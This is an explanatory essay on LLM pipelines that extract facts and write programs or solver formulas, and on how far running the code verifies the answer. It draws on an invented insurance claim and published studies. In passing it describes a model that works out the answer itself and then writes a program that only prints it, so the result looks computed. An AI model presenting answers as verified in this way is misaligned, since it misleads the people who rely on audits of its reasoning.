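# Extracted facts and executed code as checks on AI reasoning: what they verify and what they miss

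## How the pipelines work and what "verifiable" claims

A language model is an AI system that reads text and responds in text. When asked a question about a document, it can answer directly or first write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a chain of thought. Since 2022, researchers have also built systems that divide the work between a language model and conventional software. The model reads the document, lists the relevant facts in a fixed format, and writes a short program or logical formulas over those facts. The software then computes the answer. People have tried these systems on school arithmetic, logic puzzles, insurance policies, legislation and public procurement.

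These pipelines are appealing partly because ordinary software does not make mistakes halfway through a long calculation. The larger promise is that anyone who doubts an answer can inspect the facts and the program that produced it. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Neurosymbolic Reasoning for Multilingual Tasks*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2025) write that their system, NSAR, lets users "audit and verify the model's reasoning". *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking offers in regulated procurement and anticipates official decisions that are more "transparent and verifiable". Such claims can mean different things, and verifying that a program ran correctly is much easier than verifying that its output is the right answer to the question someone asked.

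### From a text to an answer

A pipeline of this kind has five parts: the source, the extracted facts, the formalization, the run and the reported answer. The source is the text that the question is about. The language model extracts facts from it as structured records, such as FACT(entity, attribute, value). The model then writes a program or logical formulas that express the rules and the question in terms of those facts. This translation out of ordinary language is called formalization. In the run, either software called an interpreter executes the program and returns its output, or software called a solver decides whether the logical formulas can all be true together. The reported answer is the sentence or number that reaches the user. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) describes two ways to produce this answer: the language model puts the solver's output back into ordinary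 language, or the system reports the output directly where people can read it as it stands.

Take an invented insurance claim. The insurer pays 80% of hospital costs above an excess of €500 (the part that the customer bears) and does not cover treatment abroad. Ana lives in Lisbon and sends in three hospital bills: €1,200 from Lisbon, €900 from Boston and €300 from Lisbon. How much does the insurer owe her? The language model might extract these facts:

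```
FACT("policy", "share_paid", 0.80)
FACT("policy", "excess", 500)
FACT("policy", "not_covered", "treatment abroad")
FACT("Ana", "home", "Lisbon")
FACT("bill_1", "amount", 1200)    FACT("bill_1", "place", "Lisbon")
FACT("bill_2", "amount", 900)     FACT("bill_2", "place", "Boston")
FACT("bill_3", "amount", 300)     FACT("bill_3", "place", "Lisbon")
```

and then write this program in Python:

```
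bills = [(1200, "Lisbon"), (900, "Boston"), (300, "Lisbon")]
abroad = {"Boston"}
covered = sum(amount for amount, place in bills if place not in abroad)
payout = 0.80 * max(covered - 500, 0)
print(payout)
```

The interpreter prints 800.0. By hand, the two Lisbon bills come to €1,500, and this insurer takes the €500 excess once, from the total, which gives 0.8 × (1,500 − 500) = €800.

Even here, the language model has added things that are not in the text. The line about `abroad` relies on the general knowledge that Boston is outside Portugal, which appears in neither the policy nor the claim. The `max` in the fourth line relies on the reasonable assumption that Ana never owes the insurer money.

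Working systems resemble this fairly closely. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives a language model the text of a health insurance policy and asks for a rule `covered(C)` in the logic language Prolog, true exactly when the policy covers claim C. The prompt lists claim facts with their permitted values, and the rule must use all of those facts and no others. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), one generated rule marks a procedure as covered "virtual care" if it is telemedicine, takes place in real time, uses audio and video, and happens at home and outside a medical facility. Both systems write rules from a policy and then apply them to claims or procedures, so a person can review each rule once and reuse it. NSAR writes a new program for each question, and a person who wants to check its results has to review every program.

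### Where the designs came from

Language models in 2022 could often set out a calculation correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Two groups proposed much the same remedy that November. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the language model write its reasoning as lines of Python, with any ordinary sentences marked as comments, which the interpreter skips. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The language model writes `tennis_balls = 5`, then `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`, and the interpreter computes the answer, 11.

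*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) supports the split with a simple calculation. If a language model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets a chain of 50 additions right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. A few lines of code can express the same additions as a loop, which an interpreter runs without error. These two methods began what is now called program-aided prompting.

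Logic came next. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) observed that reasoning by hypothesis, by cases or by elimination fits badly into a fixed sequence of program steps, so they had the language model only describe the problem and left the reasoning to a solver. For deductive puzzles, the description consisted of facts, such as `Age(Peter, 31)`; rules, which state that if certain facts are true then others are too; and a query, which is a further fact for the solver to prove. The system had four solvers, each for a different kind of problem. A "result interpreter" then turned the solver's output into an answer.

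*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only one formal language, first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if". The language model translates the given statements and the proposed conclusion into this language, and a theorem prover called Prover9 labels the conclusion True, False or Uncertain.

Later work has extended both lines. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) traces program-aided prompting into image analysis and robot control, where the generated code calls vision software or moves a machine. On the logical side, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *CPUNeSy* that researchers spent most of their effort repairing failed translations, for instance by checking the formulas and having the language model revise them. In all this work, they say, the systems accepted the execution results without checking whether the source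 supported the formulas the language model had written.

### Running a program and asking a solver

Interpreters and solvers do different jobs. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, draw the line by who searches for the solution. An imperative program states how to find the solution, so the language model has to design the method. A declarative program states what a solution is, and a solver finds one. (The programming language does not decide the matter. People often use Python to write constraints for Z3, a solver from Microsoft.)

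The Python program for Ana's claim is imperative. A declarative version needs two equations:

```
covered = 1200 + 300
payout  = 0.8 × (covered − 500)
```

A solver returns 800 for `payout`. If `payout = 800` replaces the first equation, the solver works backwards to `covered = 1500`. Someone would have to rewrite the Python program to get that second answer.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a reasoning task into three steps: parsing the text into a formal description, planning a route from that description to the answer, and executing the plan. In program-aided prompting, the language model parses and plans, and the interpreter only executes. With a solver, the language model only parses, so it can no longer make planning mistakes, but it can still parse the text incorrectly.

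A solver can also settle whether a conclusion follows from the formulas, which an ordinary run of a program does not address. Write Φ for the facts and rules as the language model formalized them, Q for the quantity in question and V for the variables. Ye and colleagues count an answer *a* as correct if

∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = *a*)

or in words: whatever values the variables take, if the facts and rules are true then Q equals *a*. Solvers typically prove such a statement by looking for a counterexample. As *Propositional Logic*, part of a guide to Z3, explains, a formula is true under every assignment of values precisely when no assignment makes its negation true. To prove that the insurer owes Ana €800, one adds `payout ≠ 800` to the two equations and asks whether all three can be true together. They cannot, so €800 follows.

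Finding one solution that fits the formulas is a weaker result than proving that the answer follows from them. If the formulas omitted the amount of Ana's third bill, €800 would be one of many payouts that fit, and none of them would follow. SatLM reports this situation as ambiguous and reports contradictory formulas as a separate result. In Python, by contrast, if two lines assign different amounts to the same variable, the interpreter keeps the later one without raising an error.

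### A valid argument and a true conclusion

In logic, a premise is a statement from which one draws a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a valid argument that every toaster is a time machine, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine. Only a valid argument with true premises, which logicians call sound, guarantees a true conclusion.

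Suppose the language model records Ana's Boston bill as a Lisbon bill. The program adds up €2,400, subtracts the excess and prints 1520.0. Every step of the program is correct, but the insurer overpays by €720. A faulty program can also print the right answer, 800.0, if it skips the second bill merely because it came second.

The designers of the 2023 systems included this condition in their guarantees. Pan and colleagues' guarantee holds as long as the problem formulation is correct. Ye and colleagues promise a correct answer relative to the parsed specification, and Olausson and colleagues promise correct deductions relative to the meaning of the formulas. In an example from *LINC*, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. The formulas omit the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover returns Uncertain when asked whether he gained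 knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that execution alone does not certify correctness, because a valid derivation from a misreported premise is just as convincing as a made-up chain of thought.

### The argument for auditability

So a good deal has to be true before a run of the program gives anyone reason to accept the answer. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. The run is correct and repeatable.
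2. The extracted facts match the source.
3. The program or formulas mean what the text and the question mean. (A formalization that keeps the original meaning is a faithful translation.)
4. Each step follows from what precedes it.
5. The reported answer comes from the run.
6. Someone can check what the machine cannot, and does.

If all six premises are true, the reported answer is correct given the source, and the user has a better reason to believe it than trust in a language model. But any one of the premises can be false even when the others are true.

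Someone who knows only that the answer is wrong can't tell whether premise 2 or premise 3 failed. If the €300 bill is missing from the extracted facts, the program computes 0.8 × (1,200 − 500) = €560. If all three bills are included but the program subtracts the excess from each one separately, the small bill drops to zero and the result is again €560. The first error is in the facts and the second is in the program. An auditor who reads the program closely and never opens the file of bills will find the misplaced excess but not the missing bill.

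Running the program is usually the safest step, but a program may depend on something that changes. Suppose one of the Lisbon bills were in dollars, and the policy converted it at the rate on the day of the calculation. A correct program would fetch that rate, and an auditor who ran it again a month later would get a different sum. Some systems also don't execute all of the code. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method called Chain of Code, in which the language model imitates an interpreter wherever the real one cannot execute the code.

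The interpreter or solver ensures that premise 4 holds for the steps inside the run, but the premise can fail when the language model draws conclusions on its own beforehand. Suppose Ana's policy made an exception for emergencies abroad and her file gave no reason for the treatment in Boston. "The treatment in Boston was not an emergency" is consistent with the file but does not follow from it. If the language model lists that sentence among the extracted facts, premise 2 fails as well, and the solver will reason from it as if it came from the file.

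Premise 5 can fail even when the program runs correctly. For example, the program could print 800.0, and the language model could then tell Ana that she will receive €880. How likely this is depends on the design. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal state that NSAR gives the user the code's output directly, while Logic-LM uses fixed rules to word some results and a language model to word others. Chen and colleagues needed an extra step for one set of multiple-choice questions. In one of these questions, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the language model then has to convert this into a time of day outside the program, counting from 11 o'clock.

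A program can also meet premise 5 literally but defeat its purpose. The language model may work out €800 in its chain of thought and then write a program whose only line is `print(800)`. The answer technically comes from running the program, but Amonkar and colleagues point out that such a formalization adds no guarantee, because the program prints the answer without computing it. The program also fails premise 3, because it doesn't express the terms of the policy.

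Premise 6 contains two conditions. One is that someone *can* check, which depends largely on provenance, a record of exactly where in the source a fact or rule came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads legislation and writes eligibility rules for a solver. The pipeline tags each piece of the source text and instructs the language model to cite the tags for every criterion it writes, so a lawyer can trace a rule to the paragraph behind it. When a citation is missing or invalid, the system looks for the passage most similar in meaning, which is a less reliable guide to the rule's source.

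Whether someone actually checks depends on time and attention. A clerk could go through the three bills in Ana's claim in a minute. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of test claims for language models that draws on real claim materials, gives a better idea of the usual workload. It breaks a single provision on disclosure into separate questions about whether the customer told the truth, whether any omission was deliberate or grossly negligent, whether it affected the insurer's decision to offer cover, and whether the insurer already knew. Its 3,780 cases contain 86,656 such true-or-false judgments, about 23 per claim, before anyone calculates an amount.

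## What running the code establishes

Of the six premises, the first is the easiest to check, because a machine can do the checking. If an interpreter gets the same program and the same inputs, it returns the same output, and anyone who doubts the result can run the program again. That guarantee starts with the saved program, and even then it depends on some conditions:

- The log contains the program and everything it read, including things like the day's exchange rate.
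- The second run uses the same software versions. Python 2 rounds 2.5 up to 3 and Python 3 rounds it down to 2, which matters if the output is a sum of money.
- The program does not call a language model, which might respond differently the next time.
- No error handler silently replaces a failed calculation with a default value.

The last condition is easy to break. This Python code looks for the largest number in a list:

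```
try:
    answer = max(numbers)
except ValueError:
    answer = 0
```

If the language model extracted no numbers, `max` raises an error, the program catches it, and the user gets a 0 that looks like any other result. The 0 is also repeatable. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) deliberately used a default that picked one of the possible answers at random when the language model wrote formulas with invalid syntax. That is a reasonable way to score an experiment, but in an insurer's system some of the decisions presented as computed would be guesses.

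A solver's result can also depend on the computer's speed, because solvers usually run under a time limit and a slower computer may not finish within it. This seems to matter little in practice. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) stopped the solver Z3 after 30 seconds, and only 1 of 4,600 programs written by GPT-4o reached the limit.

Rerunning a program is also different from rerunning the whole pipeline that produced it. Those 4,600 programs were 20 attempts at each of 230 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (the AR-LSAT set), and Ni and colleagues deliberately had the model write a new plan for each attempt. On average 39% of the programs gave the right answer, yet for 84% of the questions at least one program did. So programs for the same question often disagreed, although each would return the same answer every time it ran. An auditor needs the original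 program, since asking the system again may produce a different one.

### Three numbers in half a million words

NSAR, the system whose designers promise that users can audit its reasoning, is a good case for seeing how much of an answer running the code checks. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal tested it on collections of news articles between 2,000 and 512,000 words long. In each collection they hid three sentences, each giving a random seven-digit "special magic number" for a city chosen from a list of 23. The articles and hidden sentences were in English, Vietnamese, Swahili, Persian, Russian, Hindi or Arabic. The question, always in English, was which special magic number was the largest.

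The system splits the text into sentences and represents the meaning of each one as a list of 1,024 numbers. It represents the question the same way, then keeps the 3 to 50 sentences whose lists are closest to the question's. The language model receives only those sentences when it extracts the facts and writes its program.

When the language models GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) received the whole text, their accuracy fell to almost zero at 128,000 words. Retrieval alone, with a plain prompt, improved accuracy greatly. Retrieval missed the right sentence for only 4.6% of questions, but GPT-4o-mini still failed on a further 63.4%, and Llama 3.2 on 12.7%. NSAR raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 91.1%.

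Most of that improvement did not need any code. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.2%. A combined prompt, which added a chain of thought and two other prompting techniques to NSAR, also scored 90.2% with GPT-4o-mini and did best with Llama 3.2, at 93.8%. The test had 560 questions if each combination of seven languages, eight text lengths and five retrieval settings produced one question in each of the two runs. The 0.9-point gap between NSAR and the chain of thought would then be about five questions, which could easily be due to chance.

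The plain prompt may also have been an unusually weak baseline, because it included an instruction to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the information was missing, and the NSAR and chain-of-thought prompts did not. In a larger version of the experiment, reported in *Robust Long-Context Multilingual Retrieval and Reasoning* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2026), GPT-4o-mini failed on 52.2% of the three-number questions even though it had the right sentence. More than 45% of all its responses were "unanswerable".

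None of this is very surprising, because an interpreter can't help with the hard parts of the task, which are finding three sentences in half a million words and copying seven-digit numbers out of a text in another language. It can pick the largest of three numbers, but that part is easy.

Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal sorted the failures into those where the model had the right sentences but did not extract the target fact, and those where it extracted the fact but then wrote wrong or incomplete code. In both categories, the interpreter ran the code correctly, but the error was already in the extracted facts or the code. With NSAR, most of GPT-4o-mini's failures were in extraction and most of Llama 3.2's were in the code. With the combined prompt, Llama 3.2 had far fewer code failures and more extraction failures, so most of its failures were then in extraction. GPT-4o-mini had slightly more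 of both.

The 2025 paper's illustration of its method contains an error that running the code would not expose, however many times it was repeated. The source text gives Mumbai's number as 99999999, with eight digits, but the extracted fact gives it as 9999999, with seven. The sample program runs with either number. With the seven-digit one, it compares 9999999 with Cairo's 1234567 and would return 9999999, which is 90 million too low. This is surely a slip in preparing the example, and the 2026 manuscript has seven digits in both places.

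A second copying step is easy to overlook. On their conference poster, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal show a sample output with facts about Barcelona, Damascus and Sofia, followed by a program. The language model has typed the three numbers again in the program, and the interpreter uses only this second copy. Someone who compares every FACT line with the source has still not checked the numbers that produced the answer. A program that loaded the facts directly would remove the problem. The sample program also ends with the bare name of a variable. An interactive Python session displays the variable's value, but the same lines run as a script print nothing, so even repeating this small calculation requires knowing how its designers ran it.

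The user is supposed to see the interpreter's output, and the poster shows the interpreter supplying the number. But the last instruction in the prompt is to "output only the final answer", which the language model has to write before any code has run. If a system passed that text on, the user would receive the model's own number and an unused program. A log of the run makes it possible to check whether the final answer appears in the code's output. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) measures how often it appears in the output of at least one block of code. For several of the systems compared, a large share of the answers do not, which indicates that the model reached them by reasoning in ordinary sentences.

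Nobody in the NSAR experiments checks the facts or the code for errors, so the experiments provide no evidence about how many errors a reader would find. This matters more in the 2026 manuscript, where NSAR has a stronger competitor. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, failed on 9.7% of questions without writing any facts or code, while GPT-4o-mini with NSAR failed on 8.9%. With accuracy this close, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal argue for NSAR on the grounds that it costs less and that its code is "a verifiable proof of the reasoning process". The code proves what the interpreter computed, but the experiments don't test whether it also helps a person find the cause of a wrong answer.

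### Where execution adds accuracy

If execution adds little when the calculation is trivial, it should add more when the calculation is long. Program-aided prompting changes two things at once, because the language model writes code instead of sentences and an interpreter does the calculation. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) tests the prediction by separating these changes. It compares a model that reasons in ordinary sentences, one that writes code and works out the output itself, and one that writes code for an interpreter to run.

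The interpreter accounted for most of the gain. In 33.08% of cases, running the code gave the right answer where the model's simulation of it failed. The reverse happened in only 1.61%. The main experiments do not fully cover the strongest reasoning models, though smaller tests on such models gave mostly similar results. The tasks were all algorithmic problems with answers that software can check, which are the most favourable kind for an interpreter.

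Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in logic. They generated puzzles that need 1 to 17 steps of deduction and asked a language model whether a given statement was true, false or undetermined. The model either answered with a chain of thought or formalized the puzzle for a solver, with one attempt for each method.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
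| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

In the study's headline result, the solver pipeline "retained" 76.7% of its accuracy at 14–17 steps and the chain of thought 62.2%. Each percentage is a method's accuracy on the longest puzzles divided by its accuracy on the shortest. The gap in accuracy is about 14 points in either case.

The solver makes little difference up to five steps and a growing difference beyond that. Wang and colleagues regard the size of the advantage as an upper bound, because they built the puzzles from formal logic, which may suit a solver. But their ban on retries and voting reduces the measured advantage, since earlier systems used both to improve their translations.

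A solver's deductions don't become less reliable as puzzles get longer, but accuracy with the solver (right-hand column) still drops from 96.0% to 73.7%. The proposed explanation is that longer puzzles are harder to translate, because the language model has to define each property once and use it consistently in every formula. At 14–17 steps, the solver pipeline was also much less accurate on true statements (58%) and false ones (56%) than on undetermined ones (98%).

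One likely reason is that a broken translation tends to leave the solver unable to prove anything. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) describes how this happens in LINC, a pipeline built on the theorem prover Prover9. If the language model writes `Dog` in one formula and `CuteDog` in another, the prover cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog. It then returns "Uncertain", which follows from the formulas but is the wrong answer for the original text.

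Their experiments with small open models also show that a pipeline can be steadier without being more accurate. They tested 81 logic problems in their original form and in versions with implausible nouns but the same logic. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. With the LINC pipeline, the same model went from 60% to 57%, a difference small enough to be chance. But LINC was much less accurate on the original problems, and on a larger set of 204 ordinary problems, chain of thought beat it with all five models (77% to 57% with Gemma 3 12B, for example). Those models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

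### Programs that run and programs that are right

A wrong result from one of these pipelines can have two quite different causes. The program may not run at all, or it may run and compute the wrong thing. Researchers therefore report the execution rate, which is the share of problems for which the system produces a program that runs, separately from the accuracy among programs that run. If a failed run counts as a wrong answer, then

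overall accuracy = execution rate × accuracy among programs that run.

For Logic-LM with GPT-4 on the law school questions, Ni and colleagues give an execution rate of 32.6% and an accuracy among running programs of 60.0%, which multiply to 19.6%. From the 19.6% alone, nobody could tell whether the system mainly needed better syntax or better translations. (It needed both.)

The distinction disappears if a system guesses an answer whenever its program fails to run. Wang and colleagues' experiments had three possible answers and used a random guess after every failed run, so a system whose programs never ran would still score about 33%.

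Fixing syntax is the easier job, since the interpreter or solver returns an error message that the language model can use to repair its program. Ni and colleagues varied the number of repair rounds they allowed, with GPT-4o writing one program per question:

| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that run | Right among those | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
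| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

The third round can account for at most 2.6 points of the 9-point drop in overall accuracy in the last row, because only 2.6% of the programs still failed after two rounds. The rest of the drop probably comes from random variation in the plans and programs. It is safer to conclude that almost every program ran and more than half of the running programs still gave a wrong answer.

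Bansal and colleagues saw accuracy fall in preliminary tests of a repair loop, as Pan and colleagues had in 2023. Bansal's group attributes the fall to errors of meaning in the repaired formulas. Accuracy among running programs can also drop for a harmless reason. Suppose 80 of 100 programs run and 60 of those are right, which is 75%. If repair gets another 10 to run and 3 of them are right, accuracy among running programs falls to 63 out of 90, or 70%, although the system answers three more questions correctly. A drop like this is to be expected, because programs that need repair probably belong to harder problems.

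The execution rate also depends on what counts as running. In their full system, Ni and colleagues also discard programs that leave no possible answer or more than one, and count them as not having run. With one GPT-4o program per question, the execution rate is only 44.6%, and the accuracy among the remaining programs is 89.4%. Neither figure is comparable with those in the table above.

Programs that fail to run have become a minor problem with more recent models. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system that turns passages of text into Prolog rules and reuses them across questions. With GPT-5 mini and the open model gpt-oss-20b, 178 runs, or 2.2%, failed because of invalid Prolog. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the smallest models often wrote formulas the solver could not accept, while mid-sized models mostly made errors of meaning, which produce no error message.

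### Whether newer models still gain

The early systems were much more accurate than a chain of thought. Logic-LM with GPT-4 gained 11.55 points on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles made of simple facts and rules, and 12.38 points on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on these two sets and a third with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. The solver changed each model's average accuracy across the three sets by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. A chain of thought already scored between 96% and 100%, which left little room for improvement. On LogicalDeduction, all four models did slightly worse with the solver.

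Using a solver can make a weaker model much less accurate. GPT-5 nano solved 98.8% of the ProofWriter puzzles with a chain of thought and 45.0% with the solver, where a random guess was used whenever the translation failed. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 models almost never produced formulas that would run, because they kept working on the puzzle in ordinary language.

On the harder law school questions, Ni and colleagues compared a chain of thought with their own system, which wrote ten programs per question and took a vote. Their system raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 83.0% to 93.8% and GLM-4-Plus's from 49.1% to 80.0%. But Kimi K2.5, the newest of the three models, scored 95.7% with a chain of thought and 95.4% with the programs.

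The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these, and this test can't show whether a solver would help them. Ni and colleagues audited its 230 questions and found eight with wrong official answers and one that did not belong to its text. Someone who reasoned perfectly would therefore score about 96%, which Kimi K2.5 already reaches without a solver.

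## Whether the extracted facts match the source

Suppose the language model misreads Ana's first bill and records €1,020 instead of €1,200. The program adds up the two Lisbon bills, subtracts the excess and prints 656.0, so the insurer underpays her by €144. Now suppose the model copies every bill correctly but leaves out the exclusion for treatment abroad. The program then includes the Boston bill and prints 1520.0, so the insurer overpays by €720, as it did when the model recorded that bill as a Lisbon one.

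Both programs run without an error message and do correct arithmetic on the facts they receive. A clerk who compares each record with Ana's file will find the misread bill. The missing exclusion is harder to find because the clerk has no record of it to check against the file.

### Four properties and their checks

Extracted facts match their source if the language model copied each value correctly, attached it to the right thing, converted units and dates correctly into a standard form, and left out nothing relevant. Software can partly check each of these.

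| Error | In Ana's claim | Automatic check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | €1,200 becomes €1,020 | Search the source for the value | A wrong value that also appears in the source, such as €900 |
| Wrong attachment | Bill 1 gets "Boston" and bill 2 gets "Lisbon" | Extract the facts with two models and compare; test for implausible values | A mistake that both models make; a wrong value that is plausible |
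| Wrong unit or date | A bill in dollars goes in as euros | Copy the original unit and let ordinary code convert it; test type and range | "03/04/2026", which is a valid date in March and in April |
| Missing fact | No exclusion for treatment abroad | Require an entry for every item on a fixed list | Anything that is not on the list |

Range checks work well when a mistake produces an absurd value. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess the kidneys. Entering 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre makes the value almost 90 times too high, which any sensible limit would catch. A range check would miss a hospital bill wrongly extracted as €1,020, because that is an ordinary amount.

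The check for missing facts depends on knowing in advance what the source should contain. That is realistic for a medical score with a published list of inputs, but an insurance policy can contain exceptions that nobody thought to list.

### What a matching quotation proves

A common way to record provenance is to have the language model copy a passage from the source for every fact it extracts. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that does this when summarizing several documents. Because language models are unreliable at reporting the position of a passage, the model supplies only the words, and ordinary software finds them in the document. If there is no exact match, the software accepts a sufficiently close one, and if there is none, it drops the claim.

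Such a search can catch many errors. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a language model extracted traits such as size and toxicity from descriptions of about 410,000 plant and animal species. It proposed about 6.8 million values. The software rejected 15% of them because the accompanying quotation was not in the description, and another 0.1% because the system did not allow the trait or its value.

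A successful match proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. Suppose Ana's policy reads "The insurer pays 80% of hospital costs above €500, except for treatment abroad". A quotation that stops at the comma matches the policy word for word and supports the 80% and the €500, but it leaves out the exception. In the species project, the author read 100 of the quotations and judged that all of them supported their values, which is encouraging for short factual phrases. However, another language model had written the descriptions, so a fact that matches its description could still be wrong about the species.

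*PAGR* (2026) distinguishes what a passage asserts from what a model believes it asserts. An extracted fact is at first only a claim about what the model believes, so *PAGR* treats it as a hypothesis until it passes an independent check, such as review by a person or a second extraction model.

A passage can also be relevant but insufficient. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked language models which sentences in a document had contributed to an answer, then asked the original question again with only those sentences supplied. This reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, all now old models. When the sentences don't reproduce the answer, a person who wants to check it has to read the whole document, which can mean dozens of pages per case for the journalists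 who work with Lin and colleagues on police records.

Their own method removes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. What remains always reproduces the answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The method is also of little use for some questions. If the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce it. No short passage can show that a policy has *no* exclusion for treatment abroad, so someone has to read the whole policy to check.

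Judging whether a passage supports a statement takes interpretation, and language models don't always agree. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had three models judge whether the supplied text supported each step in a chain of thought. All three agreed on 79% of steps. People then labelled 2,044 steps from chains on which the models had disagreed. For questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the labellers found that 44% of steps in one set and 49% in another were not supported. These rates come from a deliberately difficult sample, so they are weak evidence about ordinary documents.

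The extraction step can take real information from the text but attach it to the wrong person or thing. It can also claim that information is missing when the text contains it. A search for quotations could easily miss the first kind of error, and it has nothing to search for in the second.

Some extracted facts have no matching words in the source text, so a string search can't verify them. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system in which a language model decides whether each clause of a written policy applies and a solver combines the verdicts. One clause in a policy on online posts applies if a message is "addressed at a group". The extracted fact is the word "true", and checking it takes another judgment about the message.

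### When a missing fact counts as false

How much harm an omission does depends on how the program treats things that are not listed. Suppose Ana's insurer runs the same Python program for many policies, and it reads the exclusions from the extracted facts with this line:

```
exclusions = facts.get("not_covered", [])
```

The empty brackets are the default value. If the language model found no exclusions, or found one and failed to record it, the program continues as though the policy covers everything. If the programmer had written `facts["not_covered"]`, a missing entry would have stopped the program with an error. The language model would then have to record "none" for a policy without exclusions. It could still be wrong, but an auditor would have a statement to check.

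Prolog has this behaviour built in. A rule can say that the insurer covers a bill if it is for hospital treatment and `\+ abroad(Bill)`, where `\+` means "Prolog cannot prove that". If the extracted facts omit that bill 2 was for treatment abroad, Prolog can't prove it, so it concludes that the insurer covers the bill. The theorem prover in *LINC* doesn't assume that a statement is false because it can't be proved. Its answer of "Uncertain" in the example about Harry was wrong, but it was a sign that something might be missing.

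Defaults also create a problem for quotation checks. If the software drops every fact whose quotation it can't find, it may drop a correct fact because the language model misquoted the source. *Attributable by Construction* accepts this as a minor loss, which is reasonable for a summary. In Ana's case, dropping the exclusion because of one misquoted word would cost the insurer €720. When the program treats a missing fact as "no", it would be safer to send unmatched facts to a person than to delete them.

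### How errors add up

A low error rate per fact can still mean a high error rate per answer. If an answer depends on 20 facts, each of them is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, then the probability that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If each of 20 facts independently has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of the fact sets will contain at least one error. For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.74% of the time. The test claims in *InsClaimBench* involve about 23 judgments each, so at 98% accuracy per judgment, all of them would be right in about 63% of claims.

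The independence assumption is probably false, since a confusing document tends to produce several errors at once. Without it, the share of completely correct sets could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same set, to 98%, if errors always occur together. Some errors are also harmless. If the language model misspells Ana's home city, for example, her payout stays the same.

### Medical calculators

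Medicine has the best evidence on these errors, because doctors routinely use published formulas to turn patient notes into numbers. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that one of 55 common calculators can answer. Some calculators use an equation, for instance to estimate kidney function, and others add up points for risk factors. The average note is about 530 words long, and the average calculator needs about five inputs.

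GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions correctly when the prompt included a worked example for the same calculator. Khandekar and colleagues classified each wrong answer by its earliest error. GPT-4 used the wrong formula or scoring rule on 20% of all questions, extracted the wrong facts on 13%, and made a calculation mistake on 16%. Extraction errors were probably more common than 13%, because any that followed a wrong formula weren't counted.

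One of their examples is an omission that a scoring program would read as "no". The calculator counts signs of a blood clot in the lung, including earlier clots. The note describes a scan that showed both recent and long-standing clots, but GPT-4 wrote that there was no mention of an earlier clot.

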